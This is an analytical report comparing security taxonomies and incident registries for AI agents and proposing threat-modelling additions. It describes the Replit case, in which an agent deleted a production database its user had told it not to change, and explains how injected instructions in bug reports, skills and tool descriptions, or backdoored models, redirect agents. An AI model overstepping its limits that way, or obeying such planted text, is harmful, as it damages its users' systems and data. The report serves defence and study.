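In the two attacks from 2025, the attackers got in by conventional means and then used agents to do damage, with poor results. In the attacks from 2026, agents mostly helped the attackers get in, and conventional code did the rest. This second role is more worrying because the attacker needs the agent to make only one mistake and can then rely on tested malware. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, especially since incidents involving AI attract more attention. Attackers' use of agents on victims' machines may also improve. Trent reports that newer malware adds itself to Claude Code's settings, so it runs whenever a session starts and can survive the removal of the package that delivered it.

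The company's coding agent is a greater risk than Cline's was because it already holds the deployment credential. Both agents read text that any stranger can post, but Cline's had no publishing credentials, so an attacker had to tamper with a cache and wait for the nightly release.

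## How the newer taxonomies classify real incidents

OWASP, Microsoft and MITRE had all added agents to their taxonomies by February 2026, when someone published the unauthorized release of Cline. Several categories in those taxonomies fit such an attack.

### The new categories and the evidence for them

OWASP published *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* in February 2025. It describes an agent as four parts (memory, tools, planning and the software that coordinates them) and lists fifteen threats. Most of these also affect chatbots and other systems built on language models, as Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI* points out, so the document added fewer than fifteen new threats.

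Microsoft's red team followed in April 2025 with a taxonomy of agents' failure modes. It separated failures that only agents have, such as one agent impersonating another, from older ones that agents make worse, such as poisoned memory. Microsoft now describes this first version as largely forward-looking. The red team had interviewed practitioners and modelled threats, but still had little operational experience with agents.

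In December 2025 OWASP released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, crediting more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025). Each category has a code beginning with ASI, for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), names an incident for six of the ten categories.

| Category | What it covers | Incident named at launch |
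|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, within its permissions | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone abuses an agent's credentials or delegated permissions | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party component is hostile or altered | GitHub's MCP server |
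| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Code runs where none should | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored material affects later decisions | Gemini's memory |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person acts on an agent's wrong or deceptive output | None |
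| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its intended role | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks". Yet of the six named incidents, only the Replit deletion is known to have harmed anyone, and it had no attacker. EchoLeak, the GitHub case, and the attacks on Gemini's memory and on AutoGPT, an early agent, were demonstrations. The code in the Amazon Q release failed to run. Demonstrations show that an attack can work, which is a good reason to list a risk, but OWASP's post presents them as things that agents' users have experienced.

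MITRE added techniques for attacking agents to ATLAS in October 2025, including changing an agent's configuration and stealing data through its tool calls. ATLAS also labels each technique's maturity as *feasible* if it has worked in research, *demonstrated* if it has worked against a realistic system in a test, and *realized* if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The *realized* label doesn't require the attack to have harmed anyone, so the Amazon Q attack, which harmed nobody, would still count as a realized use of its techniques.

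Microsoft's second version, from June 2026, adds seven failure modes:

- agentic supply-chain compromise;
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect an agent that is otherwise working normally;
- inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have;
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, for example with text too small for a person to read;
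- session context contamination, in which material planted early in a long session biases later steps;
- abuse of MCP and plugins;
- disclosure of the agent's internal design, such as the names of its tools or the rules for when it asks for approval.

The evidence for this version is better, because the red team had spent a year attacking deployed agents. Some of the earlier predictions turned out to be wrong. The failure the team exploited most consistently was human approval that could be bypassed. Testers wore people down with requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. They often learned how an agent worked by asking it, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on what they learned. But Microsoft reports frequencies only in phrases such as "very high", without the number of engagements, and a red team chooses what to attack. The findings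 are therefore good evidence of what skilled attackers could do to such systems, but weak evidence of what criminals do.

OWASP (2026) published the third version of its list of risks for language-model applications on August 3. To prepare it, contributors compared their own ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. Prompt injection stayed first despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and supply-chain risks fell from third to fourth. In the September announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity says that expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly on excessive agency.

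Prompt injection's first place on the list still rests mostly on judgement. The experts may be overrating it, or the records may undercount it. Undercounting is plausible because a victim can notice missing data more easily than they can identify the sentence that led an agent to send it.

These taxonomies also agree partly because some of the same people worked on them. The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy cites OWASP's fifteen threats. OWASP's review board for the agentic list included two leaders of Microsoft's red team, along with Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who had both worked on NIST's taxonomy. This overlap makes the terms more consistent, but it also means that a category found in all of these documents isn't supported by three or four independent sources.

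### Two definitions of agentic supply-chain compromise

The new taxonomies fill the largest gap in the old ones. A downloaded skill containing an instruction for the coding agent to send out its deployment credential fit no category well in NIST's 2025 edition. It now fits ASI04 in OWASP's agentic list, agentic supply-chain compromise in Microsoft's second version, and the class for skills and supply chains in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues.

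OWASP and Microsoft define the category differently. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) says ASI04 covers poisoned or impersonated tools, prompts and models that an agent loads as it runs, as well as the agent's connections to MCP servers and other agents. Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* adds datasets, registries and update channels. The payload can be code, text, data or a model's weights.

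Microsoft's definition contrasts traditional supply-chain compromise, which delivers malicious code, with a component that changes an agent's behaviour through natural-language instructions "without touching any binary". Read literally, it excludes postmark-mcp, the altered email package, because the harmful part was one line of code. It would also exclude a backdoored model.

Microsoft doesn't seem to apply the definition that strictly. It cites 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace as one reason for revising the taxonomy, and some of those were ordinary credential-stealing programs. It also advises listing every component an agent uses, including code, and checking signatures before installing plugins. The narrow definition draws attention to what older supply-chain tools miss, but a team that used it to classify incidents would have to put two malicious plugins from the same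 marketplace in different categories if the harmful part was Python code in one and English instructions in the other.

OWASP's broader version avoids that problem and is more useful to people who choose suppliers. However, knowing that an incident falls under ASI04 doesn't help much in working out how to detect it.

Microsoft also gives MCP and plugins their own entry, which covers poisoned tool descriptions and the override of one server's tools by another. A tool description from a hostile server therefore belongs in both of Microsoft's entries, since the server is a supplier and the description is text. Truong-Le and colleagues group poisoned descriptions with tool attacks and malicious skills with supply chains, and put backdoored models in a third class. All three would be ASI04 in OWASP's list. Two careful analysts reading the same reports could therefore produce counts of "agentic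 supply-chain attacks" that differ several-fold.

### Classifying Amazon Q and the GitHub case

OWASP's own examples show how hard the categories are to apply. The launch post lists Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse, although an attacker had altered the product's release, which is clearly supply-chain compromise. It lists the GitHub case as a supply-chain vulnerability, although the server was not malicious and the hostile text came from a stranger's post.

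The table classifies both incidents under six sets of rules. Only the first row comes from a published classification. The other rows apply each scheme's definitions to the facts, and the second row uses the rules Kumar and colleagues wrote for assigning OWASP's codes to incidents.

| Scheme | Amazon Q | GitHub case |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list, launch post | ASI02, tool misuse | ASI04, supply chain |
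| OWASP's agentic list, Kumar and colleagues' rules | ASI04, and ASI01 for the planted prompt | ASI01 and ASI02, perhaps ASI03 for the broad token |
| Microsoft, second version | Agentic supply-chain compromise, though the attacker also changed code | Cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's term for the indirect kind |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Skills and supply chains | Prompt injection |
| OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications | Supply chain; excessive agency | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency |
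| MITRE ATLAS | Supply-chain compromise, then attempted destruction of data | Indirect prompt injection, then theft of data through a tool |

Kumar and colleagues assign ASI04 only if a component "is hostile, compromised, or tampered with". By that rule, ASI04 applies to the Amazon extension but not to GitHub's server, which is the opposite of how OWASP classified them.

OWASP seems to have classified the Amazon Q incident by its intended result and the GitHub incident by its route. The Amazon Q attacker wanted an agent to turn its legitimate tools against their owner, while the GitHub attack reached the agent through a third party's MCP server. Each criterion is reasonable, but analysts using a list that combines them will classify the same incident differently depending on which criterion they think of first. In his later slides, Sotiropoulos keeps GitHub as the example for ASI04 but describes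 an attacker who supplies malicious metadata or parameters to the tool, which is closer to the definition than a planted issue is.

OWASP puts the Replit deletion under rogue agents, while Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* uses it as the leading example of tool misuse, which requires an agent to stay within its permissions. Both can be right, because the agent's credentials allowed it to delete the database but its user had told it to change nothing. The agent stayed within its authority if "permission" means what the software allows, but exceeded it if the term includes what the user said. None of OWASP's short definitions settles which is meant. The difference affects the fix, because somebody who files the case under tool misuse will probably restrict the tool, while "rogue agent" suggests a fault in the model.

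Vendors that use the list as a framework also disagree. Aviatrix's *Living off the Agent* classifies poisoned tool descriptions and compromised MCP servers as tool misuse, even though ASI04 names such components.

The overlap matters most when a company divides up the work. The company with the coding agent might, for example, make its build team responsible for ASI04 and other teams for the other nine categories. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026), an essay from a package-management perspective, collects scenarios involving packages from all ten OWASP categories. In one, an agent told to fix a failing build regenerates the lockfile, which records the exact package versions a project uses, and so pulls in a version with a backdoor. In another, a tool called "report" intercepts requests meant for "report_finance". The build team would know how to handle both problems but might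 never see them, because OWASP files such scenarios under several categories.

### One class or several

Truong-Le and colleagues deal with overlap by assigning each attack only one main class, based on the decisive mechanism, the step that causes the compromise. They record everything else separately, including how the attack arrived, when it became active and what it damaged. A poisoned web page and a poisoned email can therefore share a class despite arriving differently.

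A disagreement in the paper shows how the rule applies. A model had a hidden backdoor that took effect when the agent used a tool. One coder classified it as a tool attack because the harm appeared there, and the other classified it as a backdoor. The adjudicator chose backdoor because the tool itself was sound and its use only triggered the backdoor.

Before anyone resolved their disagreements, the two coders gave the same main class to 79% of the 159 attacks they could compare. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when coders always agree, was 0.75. That is a fairly good result for eight classes with such unclear boundaries, but it covers only attacks that both coders listed. One found 280 separate attacks in the literature and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 they found between them were on both lists. They agreed much better on how to classify an attack than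 on what counted as a separate attack. The final total of 284 and each class's share of it are therefore less certain than the classification.

The rule also doesn't always give a clear answer. Suppose one of the company's nine downloaded skills works normally until it finds a deployment credential, then steals it. The compromise comes through a skill, which is essential for the supply-chain class, and depends on a trigger, which is essential for the backdoor class. Truong-Le and colleagues observe that attackers can plant backdoors in skills.

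Under Howard and Longstaff's six tests for a taxonomy, assigning each attack to one class does better on exclusivity, while allowing several classes loses less information. Counts by class add up to the total number of attacks only if each attack has a single class, but several classes are more useful for choosing fixes. OWASP has gone further towards using several. Its roundup of exploits from the third quarter of 2026 assigns every incident to categories in both the agentic list and the list for language-model applications.

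### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues attempted the broadest test of how the categories fit real events. They searched 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability databases to court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Each record has a source they could retrieve and a supporting quotation from it. They excluded 52 leads without such support from every statistic.

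The registry separates how an event became public from whether it hurt anyone.

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Flaw that a finder reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

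The last two kinds make up 285 records, of which only five involved realized harm. In one, researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. Reported flaws can be harmful despite this low share. People report them so that vendors can fix them before anyone gets hurt, and if a criminal later exploits one, Kumar and colleagues may record that campaign separately.

The high share for failures without an attacker also partly reflects which incidents people notice and report. A failed attack can still leave traces worth publishing, but an agent that nearly deletes a database usually leaves nothing to report.

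Some of these records don't concern the kind of agent OWASP had in mind. Forty-four describe physical autonomous machines that don't run on generative models, and the published breakdowns imply that all 44 are among the 92 failures without an attacker. A narrower group of 336 records includes only generative systems in which the agent itself acted. Its subtotals add up to 44 attacks or attempts with realized harm and 34 harmful failures without an attacker, so even in this group a large part of the recorded harm involved no attacker.

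Incidents in which an agent goes wrong without an attacker fit poorly into schemes built around attackers, such as the one by Truong-Le and colleagues. None of the seven failure modes Microsoft added to its taxonomy in 2026 describes such an incident. OWASP's agentic list handles them better, since tool misuse, cascading failures and rogue agents can all occur without an attacker.

Security tests have the same bias toward attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that an attacker's instruction triggers every one of the 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a well-known test set for agents. An agent could pass them all and still delete a production database without being attacked, as Replit's did.

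Kumar and colleagues then assigned OWASP's agentic categories to the records. They set aside 36 records as outside the list's scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in physical machines. They made 964 assignments across the other 451 records, an average of 2.14 per record, and 350 of those records (78%) received more than one category.

Every record within the list's scope fit a category, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the ten categories are complete. Kumar and colleagues wrote the rules that matched records to categories, and they classified 175 records by those rules alone. Several categories are also broad enough to fit almost any record. A second person checked all the records but could see the existing labels, which tends to raise agreement, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no figure for how often two independent people would choose the same category.

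### Why the registry's numbers are not rates

The registry contains only public events, and the 38% in the table is the share of those that caused harm. That share would fall if researchers published more demonstrations next year, even if agents did as much damage as before. To calculate how often agents cause harm, one would need to know how many agents were running and how many tasks they completed, and nobody has those figures.

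The research site Embrace the Red, the largest source, supplied 75 of the 336 records in the narrower group, none with realized harm. Excluding it raises the share of that group's records with realized harm from 24% to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Kumar and colleagues don't account for the size of an event either, so a campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, the same as a flaw that a researcher found. There is also dispute over whether the agent acted in 113 of the records. Depending on how one settles those disputes, realized harm could account for 27% to 42% of all records in which an agent acted.

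The registry's figures on autonomy are especially easy to misuse because the mix of sources differs between levels of autonomy. In the narrower group, 8% of records about simple assistants involve realized harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. But most records about assistants are flaws that researchers reported, while most of those about fully autonomous agents are real attacks and accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of sources across the whole catalogue, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. There are good reasons to expect that autonomy increases the danger, but the size of any increase can't be measured from these records.

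Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The company benefits if the problem looks large, and its staff chose and labeled the events. They have published their rules and data so that others can check those decisions. They also warn against using the counts as rates, a warning that would be unlikely in a purely promotional document. Their planned independent process for correcting records was not yet running when they froze the data.

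*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, another public index, maintained by emmanuelgjr, has more than 7,000 entries. It covers generative AI more widely, and an index also grows quickly if its editor accepts events that a stricter editor would merge or reject. OWASP's count of "thousands" of incidents likewise depends on what its contributors accepted as an incident. The company could use any of these collections to find cases that resemble its own set-up, but not to estimate how likely one of its nine downloaded skills is to become malicious.

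## Are these new categories or old ones in a new setting?

If one of the company's nine downloaded skills turned malicious, a sceptic could say that security teams already have a category for altered software from a supplier, and that OWASP and Microsoft have only renamed it. How the skill is classified affects who deals with it. If it counts as ordinary malware, the build team can handle it with its existing scanners.

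The argument for a separate category has three premises:

- *Mechanism*: the attack works in a way that does not reduce to an older kind of attack.
- *Defence*: it calls for defences that older attacks do not.
- *Frequency*: it occurs often enough to matter.

A ranked list needs all three, including frequency, because an attack that never happens would waste a place in a top ten. An exhaustive taxonomy must include rare attacks too, so it doesn't need frequency.

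### Microsoft's claim of novelty

Microsoft calls agentic supply-chain compromise novel because its attack surface did not exist until agents began reading natural-language tool definitions from third-party registries. The surface is new, but that is weak evidence of a new risk category, since every new product creates a new attack surface. Web browsers did too, and many of the attacks on them used old techniques.

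Microsoft could make a stronger argument that both the mechanism and the defence are new. An older supply-chain attack usually succeeds only when the attacker's code runs, and defenders look for that code. A hostile tool description works without running, because the model reads it and then misuses legitimate tools. As Yang and colleagues point out, an attacker can therefore compromise an agent without changing any source code, model weights or infrastructure. There may be no bug to patch, because tool descriptions are supposed to guide agents. Reviewers also can't judge a description by itself, since a sentence about where to send email is harmless in an agent that has no email tool.

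Microsoft's documents weaken the case that these categories are new. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) calls a failure novel if nobody has observed it in generative AI systems other than agents. That definition compares agents only with other generative AI, not with earlier software. The whitepaper itself, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, counts agent impersonation as novel. In its example, an attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one, and the impostor receives the work meant for the original. STRIDE has included this kind of attack, under the name spoofing, since 1999.

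Bryan and colleagues classify indirect prompt injection and compromised tools as existing failures. Their entry on tools includes those whose responses give the agent new instructions. Microsoft could therefore call only a fairly narrow case novel in 2026, in which the hostile text is part of the component's own definition.

The defences Microsoft recommends, such as component lists and signature checks, are also mostly familiar. The main addition is scanning tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Microsoft's advice to treat those descriptions as code suggests much of the older practice still applies.

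### Thompson's compiler

The opposing case is that each part of the problem has a precedent. Both sides can cite NIST, which says that AI is software and so inherits many weaknesses of the software supply chain, but also lists new kinds of dependency, such as data collection and other companies' models, and says that finding poisoned models takes new methods.

The most famous precedent is a backdoor that leaves no trace in source code. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to plant one in the C compiler of the Unix operating system. The compiler's own source was in C, so each version of the compiler built the next:

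1. Thompson changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a password he knows.
2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this. He therefore adds a second change, which recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both changes again.
3. He compiles this version once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both changes from the source. The installed compiler puts them back every time somebody compiles the clean source.

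Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and that trusting whoever wrote it may matter more. He had read of the idea in an Air Force critique of an earlier system, so it predated 1984.

A backdoored model is the closest modern equivalent of Thompson's attack. Its harmful behaviour sits in weights that nobody can read, the training code can be clean, and a model trained on its output may pick up some of its traits. But defenders eventually found a countermeasure to Thompson's attack, described in a PhD dissertation that an annotated copy of his lecture refers to. The defender builds the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the outcome with the suspect compiler. A mismatch is a warning, because a well-behaved compiler turns the same source into the same file each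 time.

Thompson's attack also applies to models, but this remedy doesn't work for them. NIST notes that machine-learning algorithms have randomness built in, which makes verification harder. Two training runs can produce different weights even when neither has been tampered with, so a mismatch would not be evidence of an attack.

The comparison is much weaker for a malicious skill, because anyone can read a skill's text unless it uses tricks with hidden characters. The reviewer's difficulty is predicting how a model will act on it. A broader lesson from the lecture is still good advice for agents. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, took the lecture to mean that people should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do.

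### Macros, browser extensions and code that loads late

In 1999 the Melissa virus spread through a Word macro, a small program inside a file, which emailed an infected document to the first 50 contacts in a victim's address book. An agent fails in a similar way when it obeys commands in a bug report that its user wanted it to read for information. Word keeps macros separate from the text, so in 2022 Microsoft could start blocking them by default in files from the internet while people went on reading the documents. That remedy doesn't work for agents, because a bug report has no separate part for commands, and blocking the instructions in a skill would leave it nearly empty.

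Browser extensions are a better match for skills and MCP servers. People install them for convenience, give them broad access and receive updates without reviewing them. In 2021 Google removed The Great Suspender, a popular Chrome extension, for containing malware after its original developer had sold it. A changed tool description works in much the same way, and part of the remedy also applies. If an update to a Chrome extension requires significant new permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. An agent could likewise stop using a tool whose description has changed.

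The similarity between skills and browser extensions doesn't extend to permissions. A browser can block an extension from a particular site, but a skill's text has no permissions of its own and works through the agent's. Cross-server override also has no good counterpart among browser extensions, because one extension can't redirect another just by describing itself.

The essay *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain: New Frontiers, Old Vulnerabilities* compares runtime dependencies to an earlier technique, dynamic class loading, in which a program loads parts of its code while running. But such a program normally loads each component by its exact name, so a defender can usually list what it may load. Nobody can write such a list for an agent without restricting what the agent can choose.

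### SQL injection and its missing counterpart

SQL injection can happen when a website pastes whatever a customer types as a name into a database command. Developers can prevent it with a parameterized query, which fixes the structure of the command first and supplies the name separately.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In each, a system mistakes an attacker's data for instructions. The paper argues that in the older cases, attempts to recognize malicious input failed and structural separation of data from instructions worked. Course slides from UT Austin express the same view as "Old bug class, new surface".

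Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future. In December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

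David C gives the example of a recruiter's model that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden request for approval. This resembles data running as a command, but a model lacks a database's built-in separation between data and commands. Developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterized query may therefore trust a product that can't provide one. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what it can do.

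Even researchers who still consider the two attacks related accept his point about the fix. Narisetty and colleagues note that SQL has a grammar that lets software separate commands from data, while natural language has no such grammar. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way without enforcing a separation between them.

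Current models have no dependable fix, but the proof doesn't rule out one for models designed differently. It includes a comparison with ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in one memory and can't tell them apart without outside enforcement. Engineers later supplied some of that enforcement by marking areas of memory as non-executable. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists similar ideas for models, such as blocks of context that can inform a model but can't change its goals or permissions.

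Attackers can also exploit old flaws in new ways. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that turn a visitor's request into a database command. A visitor with no direct access to the database can ask for something harmful in plain English, and the model writes the SQL. Parameterized queries don't solve this, because the model writes the whole command, including its structure. Restricting the chatbot's database account to reading a few tables still limits the damage, as it does with traditional SQL injection.

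### Replacing the agent with a temporary worker

The attack would work without any AI if the company replaced its coding agent with a temporary worker who held the same credentials and followed every written instruction. A stranger could post a bug report claiming that the fix requires releasing an attached version of the product, and the worker would release it. This is social engineering, the deception of a person who has authority, and it is far older than computers.

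OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes roughly this view. In one real example, an email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorization to collect an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie successfully, so its software caps the refunds, and a similar cap can limit what a deceived agent can do.

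In December 2025, OpenAI made an earlier form of this comparison, likening prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that scams exploit human weaknesses, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits the design of the model, which its developer has to fix. The comparison therefore risks shifting the blame to users. This objection about responsibility is fair, but it has less force against OpenAI's later version, which asks developers to limit what an agent can do.

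Suppose the company in the thought experiment tells its perfectly obedient worker to ignore all instructions in bug reports. The worker will ignore them every time, but an agent given the same rule will still sometimes follow them. The agent's weakness is therefore that it can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow, not that it is obedient.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, points out that a drive-through worker asked to hand over the cash may check with the boss first, whereas a model tends to just decide. People do sometimes fail badly, as when a scammer posing as a police officer phoned fast-food restaurants and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. But each of those deceptions took a long call, while one planted text can reach thousands of copies of the same model.

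### Replacing a skill's text with a script

Suppose a skill tells the agent to send the deployment credential to an outside address "for verification", and its author then replaces that sentence with a script that uploads the credential. The author is still responsible, the marketplace should still remove the skill, and pinning a reviewed version would still keep out later changes.

The script and the sentence differ in how they can be detected and contained. A scanner can look for the part of the script that opens a network connection, but an attacker can word a request in countless ways, which is why David C is wary of filters that block known phrases. The company can contain the script by running it in a sandbox with no access to the credential. The sentence acts through the agent, so the company would have to restrict the agent, which needs the credential for its job.

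Some one-sentence instructions to a model also have no equivalent script of similar length. For example, a model asked to find the most valuable secret on a machine has to work out where to look. The attackers in the Nx case tried something similar but got little from it.

Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* calls promptware attacks "a distinct class of malware execution mechanisms" and divides them into seven steps. The phrase fits because the attacks have the same aims as ordinary malware, and only the means of execution is new. Defenders have applied the kill chain model to conventional intrusions since 2011.

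### Which categories pass the test

Whether a mechanism is new depends on how abstractly we describe it. Prompt injection belongs with buffer overflows if the description is "a system treats data as commands", but it is new if the description is "a model follows a stranger's sentence instead of its user's", which could not happen before language models.

Whether these categories are new also depends on how attacks are sorted. In *PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets and sorted them by how the text subverts the model. By that standard, poisoned tools, poisoned memory and injections between agents are "new channels carrying familiar constructions". This scheme is useful for testing models, but Damianakis and Psounis deliberately leave out how the text reaches the model, which is the main difference between a hostile skill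 and a hostile bug report.

A more practical test is to compare each category with the most similar older one. A separate category is justified if it changes what a defender looks for, who must fix the problem or which defence works. The change must be in kind, not just degree, or every new product would qualify. The test can also be used to check the middle view that Bryan and colleagues took in 2025, that some failures are new and others are old ones that agents make worse.

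| Category and nearest older relative | What a defender looks for | Who must fix it | Which defence works | Separate category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection; SQL injection | Ordinary sentences | Model developers as well as application developers | No counterpart to parameterized queries | Yes |
| Hostile text in a skill or tool description; malicious package | Wording, and its effect on other tools | Same | Pinning still works; sandboxing the component does not | Yes |
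| Hostile code in a skill or MCP server; malicious package | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Changed tool description; malicious update | A changed version, as before | Same | Pinning and renewed approval | No |
| Components that an agent chooses; dynamic loading | Choices nobody listed beforehand | The agent's owner as well as the developer | A list of approved components | Yes |
| Backdoored model; Thompson's compiler | Behaviour learned in training | Same | Rebuilding and comparing fails | Yes |
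| Invented package name; lookalike package | A different list of names | Mostly the same | Same | No |
| Agent impersonation; spoofing | Same | Same | Proof of identity | No |
| Harm without an attacker; operator error | Permitted actions that nobody wanted | Model developers as well as employers | Mostly the same | Yes, narrowly |

The middle view holds up, but the test used here divides new categories from old ones differently than Microsoft did. Bryan and colleagues classed indirect prompt injection as existing, but it meets all three criteria for a new category. Agent impersonation, which they called novel, meets none. They were comparing agents with chatbots, whereas a company deciding which of its older defences still work needs to compare agents with the systems that came before chatbots.

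Harm that an AI agent causes without an attacker is the hardest case to classify as new or old. A careless worker could also delete a live database, and narrow permissions and backups would help just as much in either case. But an employer can retrain a worker, whereas a fault in a model usually needs a fix from its developer and may affect every customer at once.

The case for treating hostile text in components as its own category is weakest on frequency. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures count text planted on the open web. They don't measure how often agents obeyed it, and they don't cover skills or tool descriptions. The malicious add-ons known to have harmed users, such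 as postmark-mcp, worked through ordinary code. A ranked list could therefore reasonably place hostile text in components below hostile code for now.

One skill can contain both, so a scheme can reasonably keep them in a single entry, as OWASP does. This is reasonable only if analysts also record whether the payload was text, code or a model's weights, because the type of payload determines which scanner could have found it.

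## What a threat model should add

Taxonomies help people classify an attack once someone has described it. Threat modeling means working out what could go wrong with a particular system, ideally before it does. Most security teams already have a method for this, and nearly all of it still works for agents, but it leaves out several questions that mattered in the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

### What a STRIDE review of the coding agent finds

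A team draws the system, goes through the STRIDE threats to each part, and chooses a response to each threat. Later it checks that the responses work and that the drawing still matches the system.

On the company's diagram, the harness with its model is a process, and so are the four MCP servers. The code repository, the skills folder and the agent's memory are data stores. Developers, people who file bug reports, skill authors and the npm registry are outside parties. Going through the six STRIDE threats would turn up problems such as these:

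- someone with a stolen token poses as the agent to the cloud host (spoofing);
- an intruder edits the agent's memory file (tampering);
- after a bad release, the log shows only the agent's account and not whose request led to it (repudiation);
- the agent prints the deployment credential in a public reply (information disclosure);
- a flood of bug reports uses up the month's budget for the model (denial of service);
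- a bug in an MCP server lets an ordinary user run commands as an administrator (elevation of privilege).

All six are worth fixing, but the reviewer could easily miss the bug report with hidden instructions. The diagram shows it as a data flow from an outside party, so the reviewer asks whether anyone could read or alter it on the way. No one read or altered this one, and it came from a valid account. The harm comes from what the model does with it. The downloaded skills also look fine, because the files in the folder are exactly the ones their authors published.

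Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* attributes the difficulty to the agent, which can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. A reviewer who looks up threats by type of element therefore has no clear place to start. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), STRIDE also assumes deterministic software and doesn't naturally cover attacks on a model's reasoning, although its categories still work for sorting threats. A separate list of 38 threats to MCP systems assigns every one to a STRIDE category. The categories are therefore broad enough, but they don't prompt a reviewer to think of the threats. Six additions to the ordinary method would do that.

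### List everything that can change the agent's behaviour

The company's existing list of dependencies probably comes from its package manager, so it contains npm packages and little else. For an agent, the list should include anything that would alter the agent's behavior if changed. Here that means the model and its exact version, the harness and its settings, the standing instructions, all twelve skills and any pages they link to, the four MCP servers with the text of every tool description, the memory file, and the packages. The team also records who can change each item.

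Prompts belong on the list too, though they are easy to leave out because a company's own staff write them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a shopping agent pays for things with signed authorizations. In one demonstration, a user asks the agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. One part of the agent should raise a warning if a proposed payment goes over the limit, but a new release has loosened the wording of that part's prompt. A merchant's listing claims that the purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and the agent accepts the explanation. The user sees no warning and approves, and the merchant charges $80.

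Every signature in that transaction is valid. The release that caused the problem changed only a prompt, so a list of code dependencies would have looked the same before and after.

### Record whose authority each action uses

Hardy's compiler had no way to specify whether it was writing a file with its user's permission or its own. A team can look for the same problem in an agent by listing, for each action the agent takes, which credential it uses and whose input could have led to the action.

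| Action | Credential | Whose text could prompt it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a bug report | The company's tracker account | A developer or anyone who files a report |
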